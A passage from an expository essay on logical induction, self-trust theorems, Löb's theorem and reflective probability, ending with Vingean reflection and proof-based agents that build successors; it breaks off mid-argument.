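An inductor can apply this to itself. Its prices are the output of a program, so anyone can prove a true statement such as "the price of φₙ on day n is between 0.6 and 0.7" by running the program. The inductor's credence in true statements of this kind therefore tends to 1, and in false ones to 0. The theorem, called Introspection, does not cover prices extremely close to either endpoint.

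Self-trust also depends on Preemptive Learning. Suppose that, for every large n, the price of φₙ reaches at least 0.8 on day n or later. Then in the long run the price of φₙ on day n is already at least about 0.8. If that price were 0.6 infinitely often, a trader could buy at 0.6, wait for the rise, sell at 0.8 and repeat. The corresponding result holds for falls, and both extend to bundles.

A logical inductor's price for a single sentence must also settle eventually, because traders could otherwise exploit its endless swings by buying low and selling high. The troll who pushed a mathematician's credence up and down forever therefore could not do the same to a logical inductor, whatever order the theorems came in.

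### Expecting no change on average

A deferral function f specifies, for each day n, the later day f(n) whose beliefs an inductor defers to. It must satisfy f(n) > n, and a program must be able to compute f(n) in a number of steps polynomial in f(n). Because this limit depends on f(n) rather than n, the function can grow very fast. It could be 2ⁿ, or the number of steps that some long computation takes, since a program can find that number by running the computation and counting. The time limit ensures that traders can identify the chosen day when it arrives. If f(n) = 2ⁿ, for example, a trader can work out on day 1,024 that 1,024 is f(10).

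From here on, m stands for f(n). A ≈ B means that the difference between A and B tends to 0 as n grows, and A ≳ B means that any amount by which A falls short of B tends to 0.

The theorems also involve expected values. Let X be a number between 0 and 1 that a formula defines, such as the output of a program. On day n, the inductor's expectation Eₙ(X) is the average of its credences in the n statements "X > 0", "X > 1/n" and so on up to "X > (n−1)/n". For example, if its credences on day 4 in "X > 0", "X > 0.25", "X > 0.5" and "X > 0.75" are 1, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2, then its expectation is 0.6. The expectation stays between 0 and 1 even if the credences are not yet coherent.

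Let X₁, X₂ and so on be a sequence of such quantities that a program can write down in polynomial time. The theorem called Expected Future Expectations states that

Eₙ(Xₙ) ≈ Eₙ(Eₘ(Xₙ)).

In the long run, the inductor's estimate of a quantity today matches its prediction of what it will estimate on a later day m. It never settles into giving low estimates today while predicting that tomorrow's will be high.

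No Expected Net Update is the version for credences. For any efficiently written sequence of sentences,

Pₙ(φₙ) ≈ Eₙ(Pₘ(φₙ)).

Let φₙ be the claim that a particular digit of π is a 7, where the digits are so far out that no efficient trader can predict them. Let m be a day by which that digit has been computed. On day n the inductor's credence in φₙ is about 10 per cent. It expects to be nearly certain on day m whether φₙ is true, but it gives only about a 10 per cent chance to becoming certain that the digit is a 7, so its expected later credence is also about 10 per cent.

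The equation must hold because a trader could otherwise keep making money from the inductor's prices. Suppose that on infinitely many days the price of φₙ is 0.50, while the inductor's expected value for the price on day m is 0.60. A trader can buy a share in φₙ for 50 cents and sell, for 60 cents, a contract that will pay Pₘ(φₙ) dollars. On day m the share sells for Pₘ(φₙ). By Introspection, the inductor's beliefs about its own current prices are nearly accurate, so the contract sells for almost exactly the same amount. The trader sells the share, buys back the contract and keeps about ten cents, then repeats the trade with a later sentence. The formal proof likewise uses Introspection to show that the share and the contract have almost equal prices on day m, and Preemptive Learning to carry that equality back to day n.

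This resembles the two-day Dutch book against people who violate reflection. Rescorla's objection to that argument, that the bookie may misjudge the later credence, does not apply here because a logical inductor publishes its credences as prices.

### Trusting a confident later self

No Expected Net Update requires only that a reasoner's present credence match its expected later credence, so by itself it allows deference to a source that is reliably wrong. Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate this with a reasoner who is sure that it will have computed the truth of φ by day m, but is also sure that it will react insanely to the answer, giving φ credence 0 if it is true and 1 if it is false. If its present credence in φ is 0.5, its expected later credence is also 0.5, so the equation holds exactly even though the reasoner doesn't trust its later self.

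The next theorem excludes such a reasoner by looking separately at the cases in which the later credence is high. This requires a way of picking out those cases. The obvious one is an indicator, a quantity that is 1 if the later credence is above a threshold p and 0 otherwise. Garrabrant and colleagues use a continuous indicator instead, which rises gradually from 0 to 1 over a short interval of width δ:

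| Value of x | Ind(x > p) |
|---|---|
| p or less | 0 |
| Between p and p + δ | (x − p)/δ |
| p + δ or more | 1 |

With p = 0.8 and δ = 0.02, a later credence of 0.80 gets weight 0, 0.81 gets weight 0.5, and 0.82 or more gets weight 1. The width δ may shrink as n grows.

More generally, let wₘ be any weight between 0 and 1 that depends continuously on the prices up to day m, according to a rule that a program can write down in polynomial time. The theorem called No Expected Net Update under Conditionals states that

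Eₙ(Xₙ × wₘ) ≈ Eₙ(Eₘ(Xₙ) × wₘ).

For example, let Xₙ be the dollar value of a bundle of goods, and let the weight pick out the cases where the later self values the bundle at more than 70 cents. If the later valuation averages 85 cents in those cases, the theorem implies that today's estimate of the bundle's value, given that one of them will occur, is also about 85 cents.

The proof again works back from day m, when the prices are known and wₘ is therefore a known number. If it is 0.5, both contracts in the equation are worth half of Eₘ(Xₙ) by the inductor's estimates that day, so their prices must be nearly equal. Preemptive Learning then implies that their prices are also nearly equal on day n. The weight must be continuous because a trader exploiting a mismatch must trade wₘ shares, and the rules require trade sizes to vary continuously with prices.

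The perverse reasoner fails this test. Let Xₙ be 1 if φ is true and 0 if it is false, and let the weight pick out later credences above 0.9. When the later credence is high, φ is false, so the left side is 0, but the right side is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5.

The theorem called Self-Trust follows from the same argument. Let Tₙ be 1 if φₙ is true and 0 if it is false. Then for any efficiently computed thresholds pₙ,

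Eₙ(Tₙ × Ind(Pₘ(φₙ) > pₙ)) ≳ pₙ × Eₙ(Ind(Pₘ(φₙ) > pₙ)).

If we ignore the blurred threshold, the left side is today's credence that φₙ is true and that the later credence in it will exceed pₙ. Dividing both sides by today's credence that the later credence will exceed pₙ shows that, conditional on this happening, today's credence in φₙ should be at least about pₙ. This holds even if the inductor's unconditional credence in φₙ is now low. Suppose that credence is 0.10, and the inductor assigns an 8 per cent chance to its later credence exceeding 0.95. It must then assign at least about 0.95 × 0.08 = 0.076 to the possibility that this happens and φₙ is true.

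The inequality holds because the indicator is positive only when the later credence is above pₙ, so the later credence times the indicator is always at least pₙ times the indicator. The inductor knows both numbers on day m, and by Preemptive Learning the inequality also holds on day n. The perverse reasoner with a threshold of 0.9 violates it, since the left side is 0 and the right side is 0.45.

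### Sentences about one's own credence

With a sharp threshold, the Self-Trust theorem would be easier to read but false, because some sentences refer to the inductor's own credence in them. A technique of Gödel's makes it possible to write such sentences in arithmetic. They are related to the liar sentence, "this sentence is false".

In the simplest case, the sentence χₙ refers to today's credence and is true if and only if Pₙ(χₙ) is below 0.8. If the price is 0.7, χₙ is true and a buyer gains 30 cents. If it is 0.9, χₙ is false and a seller gains 90 cents. A trader allowed to buy below 0.8 and sell at 0.8 or above would therefore place an order at every price. But if a trader's orders must vary continuously with the price, and it buys at one price and sells at a higher one, it must do neither at some price in between. In effect, such a trader can respond to prices only with limited precision.

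The Paradox Resistance theorem states that Pₙ(χₙ) tends to 0.8. More generally, for any threshold p strictly between 0 and 1, the price tends to p. If the price were below 0.79 infinitely often, a trader who bought on those days would make at least 21 cents each time, because χₙ would be true. If the price were above 0.81 infinitely often, a trader who sold on those days would make at least 81 cents each time, because χₙ would be false. The inductor's prices must therefore come so close to 0.8 that no efficient trader can tell which side they will fall on.

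Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to having a friend with a very precise brain scanner. The friend asks how confident you are that at exactly 10 a.m. tomorrow your credence in this very claim will be below 80 per cent. As ten o'clock approaches, becoming sure that the claim is true gives you a reason to think it false, and vice versa. A sensible person's credence ends up so close to 80 per cent that they cannot tell whether the scanner will show it below that level, although they think it about 80 per cent likely that it will.

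Now suppose χₙ refers to the later credence instead, so that χₙ is true if and only if Pₘ(χₙ) is below 0.8. By Paradox Resistance, the later credence will be extremely close to 0.8, and by No Expected Net Update, the present credence is about 0.8 too. Since χₙ is false exactly when the later credence is 0.8 or more, the inductor gives that outcome a probability of about 0.2. Self-trust with a sharp threshold would then require the inductor to give at least 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 to the combination "χₙ is true and my later credence in it will be at least 0.8". But this combination contradicts the definition of χₙ, so the inductor's credence in it tends to 0.

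The inductor is right to reject the combination. Someone who knows exactly what the later credence will be can settle χₙ by comparing two numbers, so adopting the later credence instead would mean ignoring the answer. The later self has not made a mistake either, because it cannot use its exact credence to settle χₙ without changing that credence. As with Ruth, the modest expert, learning the exact credence gives information the expert lacked.

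The inductor does not get this information from the continuous indicator. With a threshold of 0.8, the later credence in cases where χₙ is false is so close above the threshold that the indicator is expected to be almost 0. Both sides of the Self-Trust inequality then tend to 0, so the inequality holds. With a threshold of 0.78 and a width of 0.01, the indicator is 1 for all large n, because the later credence is close to 0.8 whether χₙ is true or false. The theorem then requires a present credence of at least about 0.78, and the inductor's is about 0.8. The inductor therefore keeps a credence of about 0.8 on learning that its later credence will be very close to 0.8, but drops to about 0 on learning that it will be exactly 0.8.

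The difference can affect decisions. Suppose somebody will offer the later self a ticket on χₙ for 80 cents, and the later self will buy it if its credence is at least 0.8. The later self then buys exactly when the ticket is worthless. The present self expects this to happen 20 per cent of the time, for an average loss of 16 cents, so it would rather refuse the ticket in advance. If the ticket costs 78 cents, the later self will buy it in either case. The present self then expects an average gain of two cents and has no reason to object.

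### Comparison with reflection and Total Trust

Most of the rules from earlier sections have a counterpart here, with a small error and a blurred condition in place of an exact one:

| Rule, with the later self as the source | Closest theorem | What the inductor satisfies in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| Matching in expectation: present credence equals expected later credence | No Expected Net Update | The same equation, approximately |
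| Van Fraassen's principle: credence r, given a later credence of exactly r | No Expected Net Update under Conditionals | A credence between about a and b, given a later credence between a and b |
| Threshold form: credence at least t, given a later credence of at least t | Self-Trust | The same inequality, approximately, with a blurred threshold |
| Total Trust: estimate of any quantity at least t, given a later estimate of at least t | No Expected Net Update under Conditionals | The same inequality, approximately, with a blurred threshold, for quantities between known bounds |

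The entry for van Fraassen's principle comes from choosing a weight that is positive only if the later credence is between, say, 0.60 and 0.61. The right side of the theorem is then between 0.60 and 0.61 times the expected weight, and so is the left side, apart from a vanishing error. The inductor therefore satisfies reflection to within one percentage point. The same argument works for any range of positive width, however narrow.

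The exact principle fails for a sentence χ that is true if and only if the later credence in χ is below 0.8. Learning the exact value of that credence should move P's credence in χ to 1 if the value is below 0.8, and to 0 otherwise. Van Fraassen's equation therefore fails for χ at every value of r, including the extremes, because a later credence of 0 makes χ true and a later credence of 1 makes it false. Unlike in the counterexamples of the drug LSQ and the forgotten dinner, the later self may have reasoned well and forgotten nothing.

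Total Trust cannot hold exactly either, if P can express a sentence χ which says that the source's credence in χ is below 0.8. If P thinks the source might report 0.8 or more for χ, then on learning that it has, P should give χ a credence of 0, which violates the threshold form. If P is sure that the source will report less than 0.8, then P is certain of χ and gives its negation a credence of 0. But a source that is coherent about χ and its negation will then give the negation more than 0.2, which violates the threshold form for the negation. Dorst and colleagues' rule can therefore hold exactly only for a set of statements that excludes such sentences. Arithmetic includes them if the source's credences are the output of a program.

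The blurred form of Total Trust goes further than Self-Trust because it covers bets with several possible payoffs, not only the truth of single statements. Dorst and colleagues found that one can trust a source's credence in every statement and still be wrong to let the source decide about such a bet. For an inductor, No Expected Net Update under Conditionals applies to the payoffs directly. If its weight picks out the cases where the later self estimates the payoff at more than t, the inductor's present estimate of the payoff in those cases is at least about t.

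The simple reading of these theorems depends on dividing by a probability, which can hide how little the theorems require when that probability is small. Suppose the inductor gives a probability of 1/n to its later credence in φₙ being above 0.95. Both sides of the Self-Trust inequality then tend to 0, whatever the inductor would believe about φₙ on learning that its later credence will be that high. Self-Trust therefore restricts what the inductor would believe on learning of its later confidence only if the probability it gives to that confidence does not tend to 0.

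The results also differ from van Fraassen's principle in what they count as the later self. In the theorems, Pₘ is the output of a particular program on day m. The program is the same every day, and its list of theorems only grows, so nothing corresponds to taking LSQ or forgetting a dinner. If a fault in the computer made it display a different number, that number would not be Pₘ, and the inductor would not have to defer to it. Van Fraassen similarly denied that what a person mutters in their sleep is their opinion. This kind of exclusion is easier to defend for a program, because the code determines which outputs belong to it, whereas a person has to judge whether next month's opinion will result from sound reasoning or from exhaustion.

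### Why a single credence has no guarantee

All the theorems describe what happens as n grows without limit. They would still hold if someone replaced the inductor's prices for the first billion days with arbitrary numbers. The altered prices would still form a logical inductor, because a trader can make only a limited profit over a fixed number of days and the definition rules out only unlimited profit. During those days, the inductor might violate every form of deference discussed above.

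Nor can we work out how long to wait. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that no program can compute, for every provable sentence and every margin ε, a day after which the inductor's credence will stay above 1 − ε. Suppose there were such a program. To find out whether a sentence φ is provable, we could search for a proof while watching the inductor's credence in φ. If φ is provable, the search eventually finds a proof. If it is not, the credence settles at some value below 1. For a small enough margin, the credence will then be below 1 − ε at some point after the day the program gave, so we would know that there is no proof. This procedure would decide which sentences are provable, and logicians have shown that no program can do that.

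The inductor that Garrabrant and colleagues construct also learns slowly because it gives very little initial weight to traders far down its list. The k-th trader, with a budget of b dollars, receives a weight of 2 to the power −(k + b). If the trader that notices some pattern is number 1,000 and has a budget of one dollar, its orders start with a weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰¹. It may have to make an astronomical number of successful trades before it has much effect on prices. Garrabrant and colleagues call the algorithm theoretically interesting but impractical, and note that it cannot focus its computation on the questions that matter for a decision.

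The theorems do apply to a single conjecture, but this is of little use to P. We can let every φₙ be Goldbach's conjecture, since a sequence that repeats one sentence is easy to write down. No Expected Net Update then implies that the gap between the inductor's credence in the conjecture and its expected later credence tends to 0. But on day one million the gap could be 0.001 or 0.5, and P cannot tell which from the theorem. Nor does a credence of 0.9 imply that the conjecture is 90 per cent likely by any standard that P has reason to accept.

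The same problem arises for anyone who needs a credence by a deadline. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, considers programs that read each other's source code before deciding whether to cooperate. Such a program might not yet have a proof of what its opponent will do, and Levine points to logical induction as a precise way for it to have graded confidence without one. The theorems eventually constrain the program's credences if it meets an endless series of opponents and another program can efficiently write down the question about each one. But when it has to choose a move against one opponent today, the theorems don't limit how far its credence may be from the one it expects to have after more thought.

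## Why a reasoner cannot endorse everything it could prove

If Q sends P a proof of φ from axioms that both accept, P can check it without judging how reliable Q is, as it would have to with a single credence. Checking takes time, which P could save by deciding in advance that whatever Q proves from those axioms is true. But this rule goes beyond accepting the axioms, because P cannot derive it from them unless they are inconsistent.

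### The soundness schema

Let T be a consistent theory that includes basic arithmetic and whose axioms a program can list. Peano arithmetic is the standard example. Because proofs are strings of symbols, we can encode them as numbers, and "T proves φ" becomes the arithmetical statement that some number encodes a proof of φ. Logicians abbreviate this statement as □φ. The soundness schema for T consists of every statement of the form

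□φ → φ

which reads "if T proves φ, then φ". The schema needs a separate statement for each φ because T has no way to express "everything T proves is true" in one sentence. Alfred Tarski proved in 1936 that a theory of this kind cannot define truth for its own language.

When φ is "0 = 1", T's soundness schema yields the statement "if T proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1". Because T refutes 0 = 1, this statement amounts to the claim that T never proves 0 = 1, which means that T is consistent. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem (1931) states that no consistent theory of this kind proves its own consistency, so T cannot prove this statement if T is consistent.

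The trouble extends beyond absurd statements like 0 = 1. Martin Löb showed in 1955 that T proves "if T proves φ, then φ" only if T already proves φ, a result known as Löb's theorem.

### Deriving Löb's theorem

The proof uses three facts about T, known as the provability conditions:

1. If T proves φ, then T proves □φ. T can confirm by calculation that a given proof is correct.
2. T proves □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ). Joining a proof of "φ implies ψ" to a proof of φ gives a proof of ψ.
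3. T proves □φ → □□φ. This is the first condition again, but now T itself proves it.

Gödel's technique for writing self-referential sentences also gives, for any φ, a sentence L such that T proves L ↔ (□L → φ). In English, L is roughly "if T proves this sentence, then φ".

Now suppose that T proves □φ → φ.

| Step | T proves | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | L → (□L → φ) | Choice of L |
| 2 | □(L → (□L → φ)) | Condition 1, from step 1 |
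| 3 | □L → □(□L → φ) | Condition 2, from step 2 |
| 4 | □L → (□□L → □φ) | Condition 2, from step 3 |
| 5 | □L → □□L | Condition 3 |
| 6 | □L → □φ | Steps 4 and 5 |
| 7 | □L → φ | Step 6 and the supposition |
| 8 | L | Step 7 and the choice of L |
| 9 | □L | Condition 1, from step 8 |
| 10 | φ | Steps 7 and 9 |

Gödel's second theorem is the special case where φ is "0 = 1". If T proved its own consistency, step 10 would be a proof of 0 = 1.

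The instances of the schema that T can prove are therefore useless for deference. T proves "if T proves Goldbach's conjecture, then the conjecture is true" only if T proves the conjecture itself, and in that case P could rely on the proof instead.

### Stronger theories and extra axioms

A reasoner also cannot endorse everything proved by a source with a stronger theory. Suppose P reasons in a theory T, and Q reasons in a theory T′ that contains all of T's axioms and some others. If T proved "if T′ proves φ, then φ", it would also prove "if T proves φ, then φ", because T can prove that every proof in T is a proof in T′. By Löb's theorem, T would then prove φ. So if P reasons in Peano arithmetic, P cannot prove that whatever Q proves in ZF is true.

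A reasoner can trust a weaker theory. ZF proves every instance of the soundness schema for Peano arithmetic, so someone reasoning in ZF can endorse all of that theory's proofs in advance. But P usually wants to defer to someone who knows more. If Q has the same axioms as P and more computing time, Q's proofs are proofs in T, so Löb's theorem applies to them directly. The same difficulty arises for an agent that wants to build a successor with the same axioms as itself.

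P could add T's soundness schema to T as new axioms. If T is sound, the enlarged theory is sound too, and it proves that T's theorems hold. But it does not prove that its own theorems hold, so P would need another schema for the enlarged theory, and so on. P cannot avoid this regress by adding a single schema that covers the enlarged theory, including the new axioms. That theory would prove "if this theory proves φ, then φ" for every φ, so by Löb's theorem it would prove every φ, including 0 = 1.

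Löb's theorem is not a reason to doubt Peano arithmetic. It restricts what a theory proves, and people can believe things that a theory they accept does not prove. Someone who thinks the axioms of Peano arithmetic are true has good reason to think its theorems are true as well. The restriction matters most for a reasoner whose beliefs are exactly the theorems of some theory.

### Accepting one proof

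Even that reasoner can accept any particular proof. For each number n, T proves

"if n encodes a proof of φ, then φ".

For each number n, T proves the conditional "if n encodes a proof of φ in T, then φ". If n does encode such a proof, T proves φ, and the conditional follows. If n does not, T can prove this by calculation, and the conditional again follows. The soundness schema makes the same claim for all n at once, but by Löb's theorem T proves this generalisation only if it proves φ.

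When Q sends a proof, P can follow the steps and reach φ without any belief about soundness. If Q only announces that a proof exists, P has learned □φ and needs the soundness schema to infer φ. P could instead search for the proof, and would eventually find it if Q was telling the truth, but P wanted to defer to Q to avoid that search.

### From consistency to credence

P cannot prove in T that T is consistent, but P can have a high credence that it is. For many important statements, a high credence is all that P needs.

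Goldbach's conjecture states that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. A program can check this for any given number by trying all pairs of smaller primes. If the conjecture is false, some even number above 2 fails the check, and the theory T can prove that it fails because T can reproduce any finite calculation. If T also proved the conjecture, it would contradict itself. So if T is consistent and proves the conjecture, the conjecture is true.

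The argument works for any statement of the form "every number passes this computable test". One example is the result that no halting five-state Turing machine runs longer than Marxen and Buntrock's, since a program can check whether a given machine halts at exactly a given later step. To rely on the Coq proof of that result, readers need to believe that Coq checks proofs correctly and that its underlying theory is consistent, but not that everything provable in the theory is true.

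Suppose P's credence that T is consistent is 0.98, and P's credence that the proof Q reports exists is 0.95. Call these statements C and R. The probability that C is false is 0.02 and the probability that R is false is 0.05, so the probability that at least one of them is false is at most 0.07. If both are true, so is φ. Therefore

P(φ) ≥ P(C) + P(R) − 1 = 0.98 + 0.95 − 1 = 0.93.

P only has to have coherent credences in C, R and φ and see that C and R together imply φ; P does not have to assume that C and R are independent. P's credence in φ may be higher than 0.93, because φ could be true even if T is inconsistent or Q's proof has a gap.

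When P relies on many proofs, P must allow for a possible mistake in every report, but for a possible inconsistency only once. Suppose Q reports proofs of ten such statements, and P has a credence of 0.95 in each report. P's credence that all ten statements are true must then be at least 1 − 0.02 − 10 × 0.05 = 0.48. With a hundred reports the formula gives a negative number, which is no constraint, so P can be confident in each of Q's results and still have little confidence that all of them are right.

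### Statements that need more than consistency

The twin prime conjecture has a different logical form from Goldbach's. If it is false, there is a last pair of twin primes, but no finite calculation can show that it is the last. T may be unable to prove this either, in which case T could prove the false conjecture and still be consistent.

A consistent theory can also prove a false claim that some number passes a test. If ZF is consistent, so is ZF plus the axiom that the 748-state machine halts. This theory proves that the machine halts eventually, but for every number of steps anyone could name, it also proves that the machine has not halted by then. These theorems never formally contradict the claim that it halts. When Q claims that some number passes a test, P can ask for the number and check it. P can't check the twin prime conjecture this way, because no list of pairs from Q would show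 whether there are infinitely many.

For these statements, P needs a credence in the relevant part of the soundness schema. Let S be "if T proves φ, then φ". Since S and R imply φ, the same calculation gives P(φ) ≥ P(S) + P(R) − 1. By Löb's theorem, T cannot prove S unless it proves φ, but this does not limit P's credence in S. In practice, the difficulty is finding evidence for S. If T is inconsistent, a long enough search will find a contradiction, so every failed search is some evidence of consistency. But a false theorem about twin primes might never conflict with anything P could calculate.

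### What logical inductors believe about consistency

P's credence of 0.98 in consistency has to come from somewhere. Garrabrant and colleagues examine what a logical inductor comes to believe on this subject from its list of theorems. Take an inductor that learns the theorems of Peano arithmetic, and let Con(k) be the statement that no proof of a contradiction in Peano arithmetic has k or fewer symbols. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, then for any computable function f,

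Pₙ(Con(f(n))) ≈ 1.

The function f can grow as fast as you like. For example, f could specify a program that tries a new method of finding a contradiction for each n. By day n, the inductor comes to expect the n-th attempt to fail, even if that attempt would run far longer than n days.

Peano arithmetic proves each Con(k) separately, by checking the finitely many strings of up to k symbols, so Gödel's theorem does not prevent the inductor from coming to believe these statements. The proofs may be enormous, but the statements are short, because a program can write down Con(f(n)) using the code for f and the number n, without computing f(n). The statements are therefore a sequence of theorems that can be written down efficiently, and Provability Induction implies that the inductor comes to believe them.

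The same inductor also learns to trust stronger theories. Peano arithmetic cannot prove that ZF is consistent, but it can check any finite number of strings for a contradiction in ZF. If ZF is consistent, the inductor's credence that ZF has no contradiction of at most f(n) symbols tends to 1 as well. A reasoner with weak axioms thus comes to defer to a theory with stronger ones, which the soundness schema did not allow.

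Garrabrant and colleagues concede that these two theorems are unimpressive by themselves, since a program could satisfy both by assuming that every theory is consistent until someone finds a contradiction. But they also prove that if a program can efficiently write down a sequence of inconsistent theories, the inductor's credence on day n that the n-th theory is inconsistent tends to 1, even if the shortest contradictions are far too long to find by then.

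Peano arithmetic neither proves nor refutes the general statement "Peano arithmetic is consistent", so the inductor's credence in it converges to a value strictly between 0 and 1. To see why the credence cannot tend to 0, consider a trader who starts with one dollar, spends 50 cents on a share in the statement when the price falls below 50 cents, spends 25 cents on another when it falls below 25 cents, and so on. Because Peano arithmetic never refutes the statement, some assignment of truth values compatible with the theorems proved so far always makes each share worth a dollar. If the price tended to 0, the trader could accumulate any number of shares while risking only one dollar. A trader who buys shares in the negation in the same way prevents the price from tending to 1, because Peano arithmetic never proves the statement either.

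The Peano arithmetic theorems on the inductor's list leave the question open because they are also true of some structures that contain more than the ordinary numbers. The extra members, called non-standard numbers, are larger than every ordinary number, and in some of these structures one of them counts as encoding a proof of 0 = 1.

An inductor's limiting credence in a theory's consistency does not have to be high. Garrabrant and colleagues prove a lower bound for any sentence the axioms do not refute, but it shrinks exponentially with the length of the shortest program that writes the sentence. Suppose an inductor's limiting credence in the consistency of ZF is 0.6, and someone finds a proof of Goldbach's conjecture in ZF. The inductor will become certain that the proof exists, but the rule linking consistency to credence requires only that its limiting credence in the conjecture be at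 least 0.6.

Trust up to a computable length is more useful if P only wants to apply the conjecture to a particular even number, m. If m were a counterexample, ZF could prove this by a calculation whose length we can bound in advance. Combined with the proof of the conjecture, that calculation would give a bounded-length proof of a contradiction in ZF. P can therefore conclude that m satisfies the conjecture without believing that ZF is consistent at every length.

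Garrabrant and colleagues see an advantage in the inductor remaining undecided, because it can then adopt a new axiom by conditioning on it. Conditioning on "Peano arithmetic is consistent" produces a logical inductor for the theory with that axiom added, but conditioning on "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent" also produces a logical inductor for a consistent theory. This second inductor comes to assign a probability near 1 to the existence of a contradiction, but a low probability to any particular search finding one. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, no calculation will ever show the inductor that the contradiction does not exist.

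### A probability function that describes itself

Tarski's theorem prevents a theory from defining truth for its own language, but the theory may still be able to describe a set of credences in its own sentences. In 2013 Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász proved that such credences can describe themselves almost exactly. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which hosted the work, calls the result a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem in its post *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013). The post's excerpt from the paper criticises an older response to the liar sentence, that of treating such sentences as neither true nor false, because it also leaves many ordinary self-referential statements undefined and the language cannot express which ones.

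Let Pr be a coherent probability function on the sentences of a language that includes a symbol for Pr itself. Suppose that Pr gives probability 1 to the axioms of T. The four authors showed that Pr can also satisfy the following principle for every sentence φ and all fractions a and b:

if a < Pr(φ) < b, then Pr("a < Pr(φ) < b") = 1.

If Pr(φ) is 0.7, for example, Pr assigns probability 1 to the claim that Pr(φ) lies between 0.6999 and 0.7001, but not necessarily to the claim that Pr(φ) is exactly 0.7.

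A reasoner cannot know its own credences exactly because of sentences such as χ, which is true if and only if Pr(χ) is below 0.8. If the reasoner were certain of the exact value of Pr(χ), it could work out whether χ is true, and Pr(χ) would change. Under the approximate principle, Pr(χ) is 0.8, and a logical inductor's credence in such a sentence also approaches 0.8.

To prove that such a function exists, take any coherent probability function X that gives the axioms probability 1, and list all the true statements about X of the form "the probability of φ is between a and b". Let F(X) be the set of coherent functions that give probability 1 to the axioms and to everything on this list. We need an X that belongs to its own F(X), because such an X gives probability 1 to every statement on the list of truths about itself.

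The simplest case is χ alone, where X is a single number x. If x is below 0.8, any function that is certain that Pr(χ) is very close to x must give χ probability 1. If x is above 0.8, it must give χ probability 0. If x is exactly 0.8, the list does not determine whether Pr(χ) is below 0.8, so χ may have any probability from 0 to 1. A graph of the permitted probabilities against x stays at height 1 until x reaches 0.8, drops vertically to 0, and stays there. The diagonal line, on which the permitted probability equals x, crosses the vertical part at height 0.8.

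Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees such a crossing for all the sentences at once if four conditions hold. The coherent functions must form a suitable space, which they do. Each F(X) must contain the average of any two of its members, which it does because if two functions assign probability 1 to a statement, so does their average. The other two conditions are that F(X) is never empty and that the graph of F has no missing points.

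F(X) is never empty. We can take any structure in which T's axioms are true and interpret the symbol Pr as X, which makes everything on the list true. The function that gives probability 1 to the sentences true in that structure, and 0 to the rest, then belongs to F(X).

To check the last condition, suppose the functions X₁, X₂, … approach X, while members of F(X₁), F(X₂), … approach Y. If X(φ) lies strictly between a and b, then so does Xₖ(φ) for every large k. For those k, the members of F(Xₖ) are certain of "a < Pr(φ) < b", so Y is too, and Y belongs to F(X). The argument would fail if the principle included the endpoints, because X(φ) could be exactly 0.8 while every Xₖ(φ) was slightly higher. The graph for χ would then be missing most of its vertical line, and the diagonal would pass through the gap.

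### Knowing one's credences without trusting them

This argument shows that Pr exists, but Pr cannot be computed, because no computable function is both coherent and certain of all T's theorems. Logical inductors are computable, but they only approach coherence in the limit.

The result also gives P no reason to defer to Pr. Suppose Goldbach's conjecture is true but T does not prove it. Then we can consistently add the axiom "Goldbach's conjecture is false" to T and apply the 2013 theorem to the enlarged theory. The resulting function assigns probability 1 to correct estimates of all its own credences, to within any margin, but it also assigns probability 1 to the false axiom. The Self-Trust theorem for logical inductors at least compares present credences with those of a later self that has seen more proofs. The 2013 principle involves only one set of credences, so it cannot show that thinking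 for longer improves them.

Pr cannot even believe that the principle holds in general. *Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence* proves that any coherent function satisfying the principle must give probability 0 to the statement that it is coherent and the principle holds for all sentences. The post came out of an attempt to find a function that gave its own reflection principle positive probability, however small. Conditioning on the principle, perhaps repeatedly, could then have produced functions with more trust in themselves.

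To see why this fails, call the combined statement K, and let G be a sentence that is true if and only if Pr(G) is below 1. Suppose K is true. If Pr(G) were below 1, Pr would assign probability 1 to the statement that Pr(G) is below 1, and therefore to G, which is a contradiction. So K implies that Pr(G) is 1, and hence that G is false. If Pr assigned K a positive probability, it would have to assign G a probability below 1. By the principle, it would then assign probability 1 to the statement that Pr(G) is below 1, and therefore to G, which is again a contradiction.

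A function that satisfies the principle for every sentence can still assign probability 1 to its own coherence, but it must then also assign probability 1 to the claim that the principle fails for some sentence.

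## Trusting a successor whose conclusions cannot be predicted

P sometimes has to decide whether to rely on another reasoner before hearing its conclusions. Programmers do this whenever they run a program that is better than they are at its task. Deep Blue's programmers did not know which moves their chess computer would make against the world champion, Garry Kasparov, but they knew how it searched for moves. According to Arbital's *Vingean reflection*, this gave them a well-justified belief that it would try to win. Vingean reflection, named after the novelist Vernor Vinge, is reasoning about an agent whose exact conclusions one cannot predict. The agent may be a successor the reasoner is building or the reasoner's later self. A chess player who decides to think for another minute cannot predict what they will think, but must expect those thoughts to be aimed at winning.

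If Deep Blue's programmers could have predicted its every move, they could have beaten Kasparov without it. Likewise, if a reasoner could work out everything its successor will conclude, it could adopt those conclusions now and would have no need to defer. MIRI's *New report* (2015) summarises a paper in which Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares discuss the Vingean principle, which is that an agent has to reason about smarter successors in abstract terms, because if it could predict their actions in detail, it would already be as smart as they are. They argue that the usual model of a rational agent, which maximises expected utility, does not reflect this principle. They therefore studied agents that rely on formal proofs, although they thought it unlikely that real agents would base all their behaviour on proofs.

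### An agent that acts only on proofs

*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) describes an agent with a fallback action, such as doing nothing, and a "suggester", a clever program that the designers do not fully trust. The suggester may propose another action, but it must supply a proof in a theory T that the action's expected utility is at least as high as the fallback's. The agent checks the proof, then takes the proposed action if the proof is valid and the fallback if it is not. Anyone who believes that T's theorems are true can therefore trust the agent to do at least as well in expectation as the fallback, whatever the suggester proposes.

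Now suppose the suggester proposes that the agent turn itself into a successor of the same design, with its own suggester, its own fallback and a theory T′. The agent needs a proof in T that this is at least as good as its present fallback. The natural argument has five steps:

1. The value of creating the successor is the average value of what the successor will do, taken over the observations it might make.
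2. If the successor always took its own fallback action, the result would be at least as good as the present agent's fallback.
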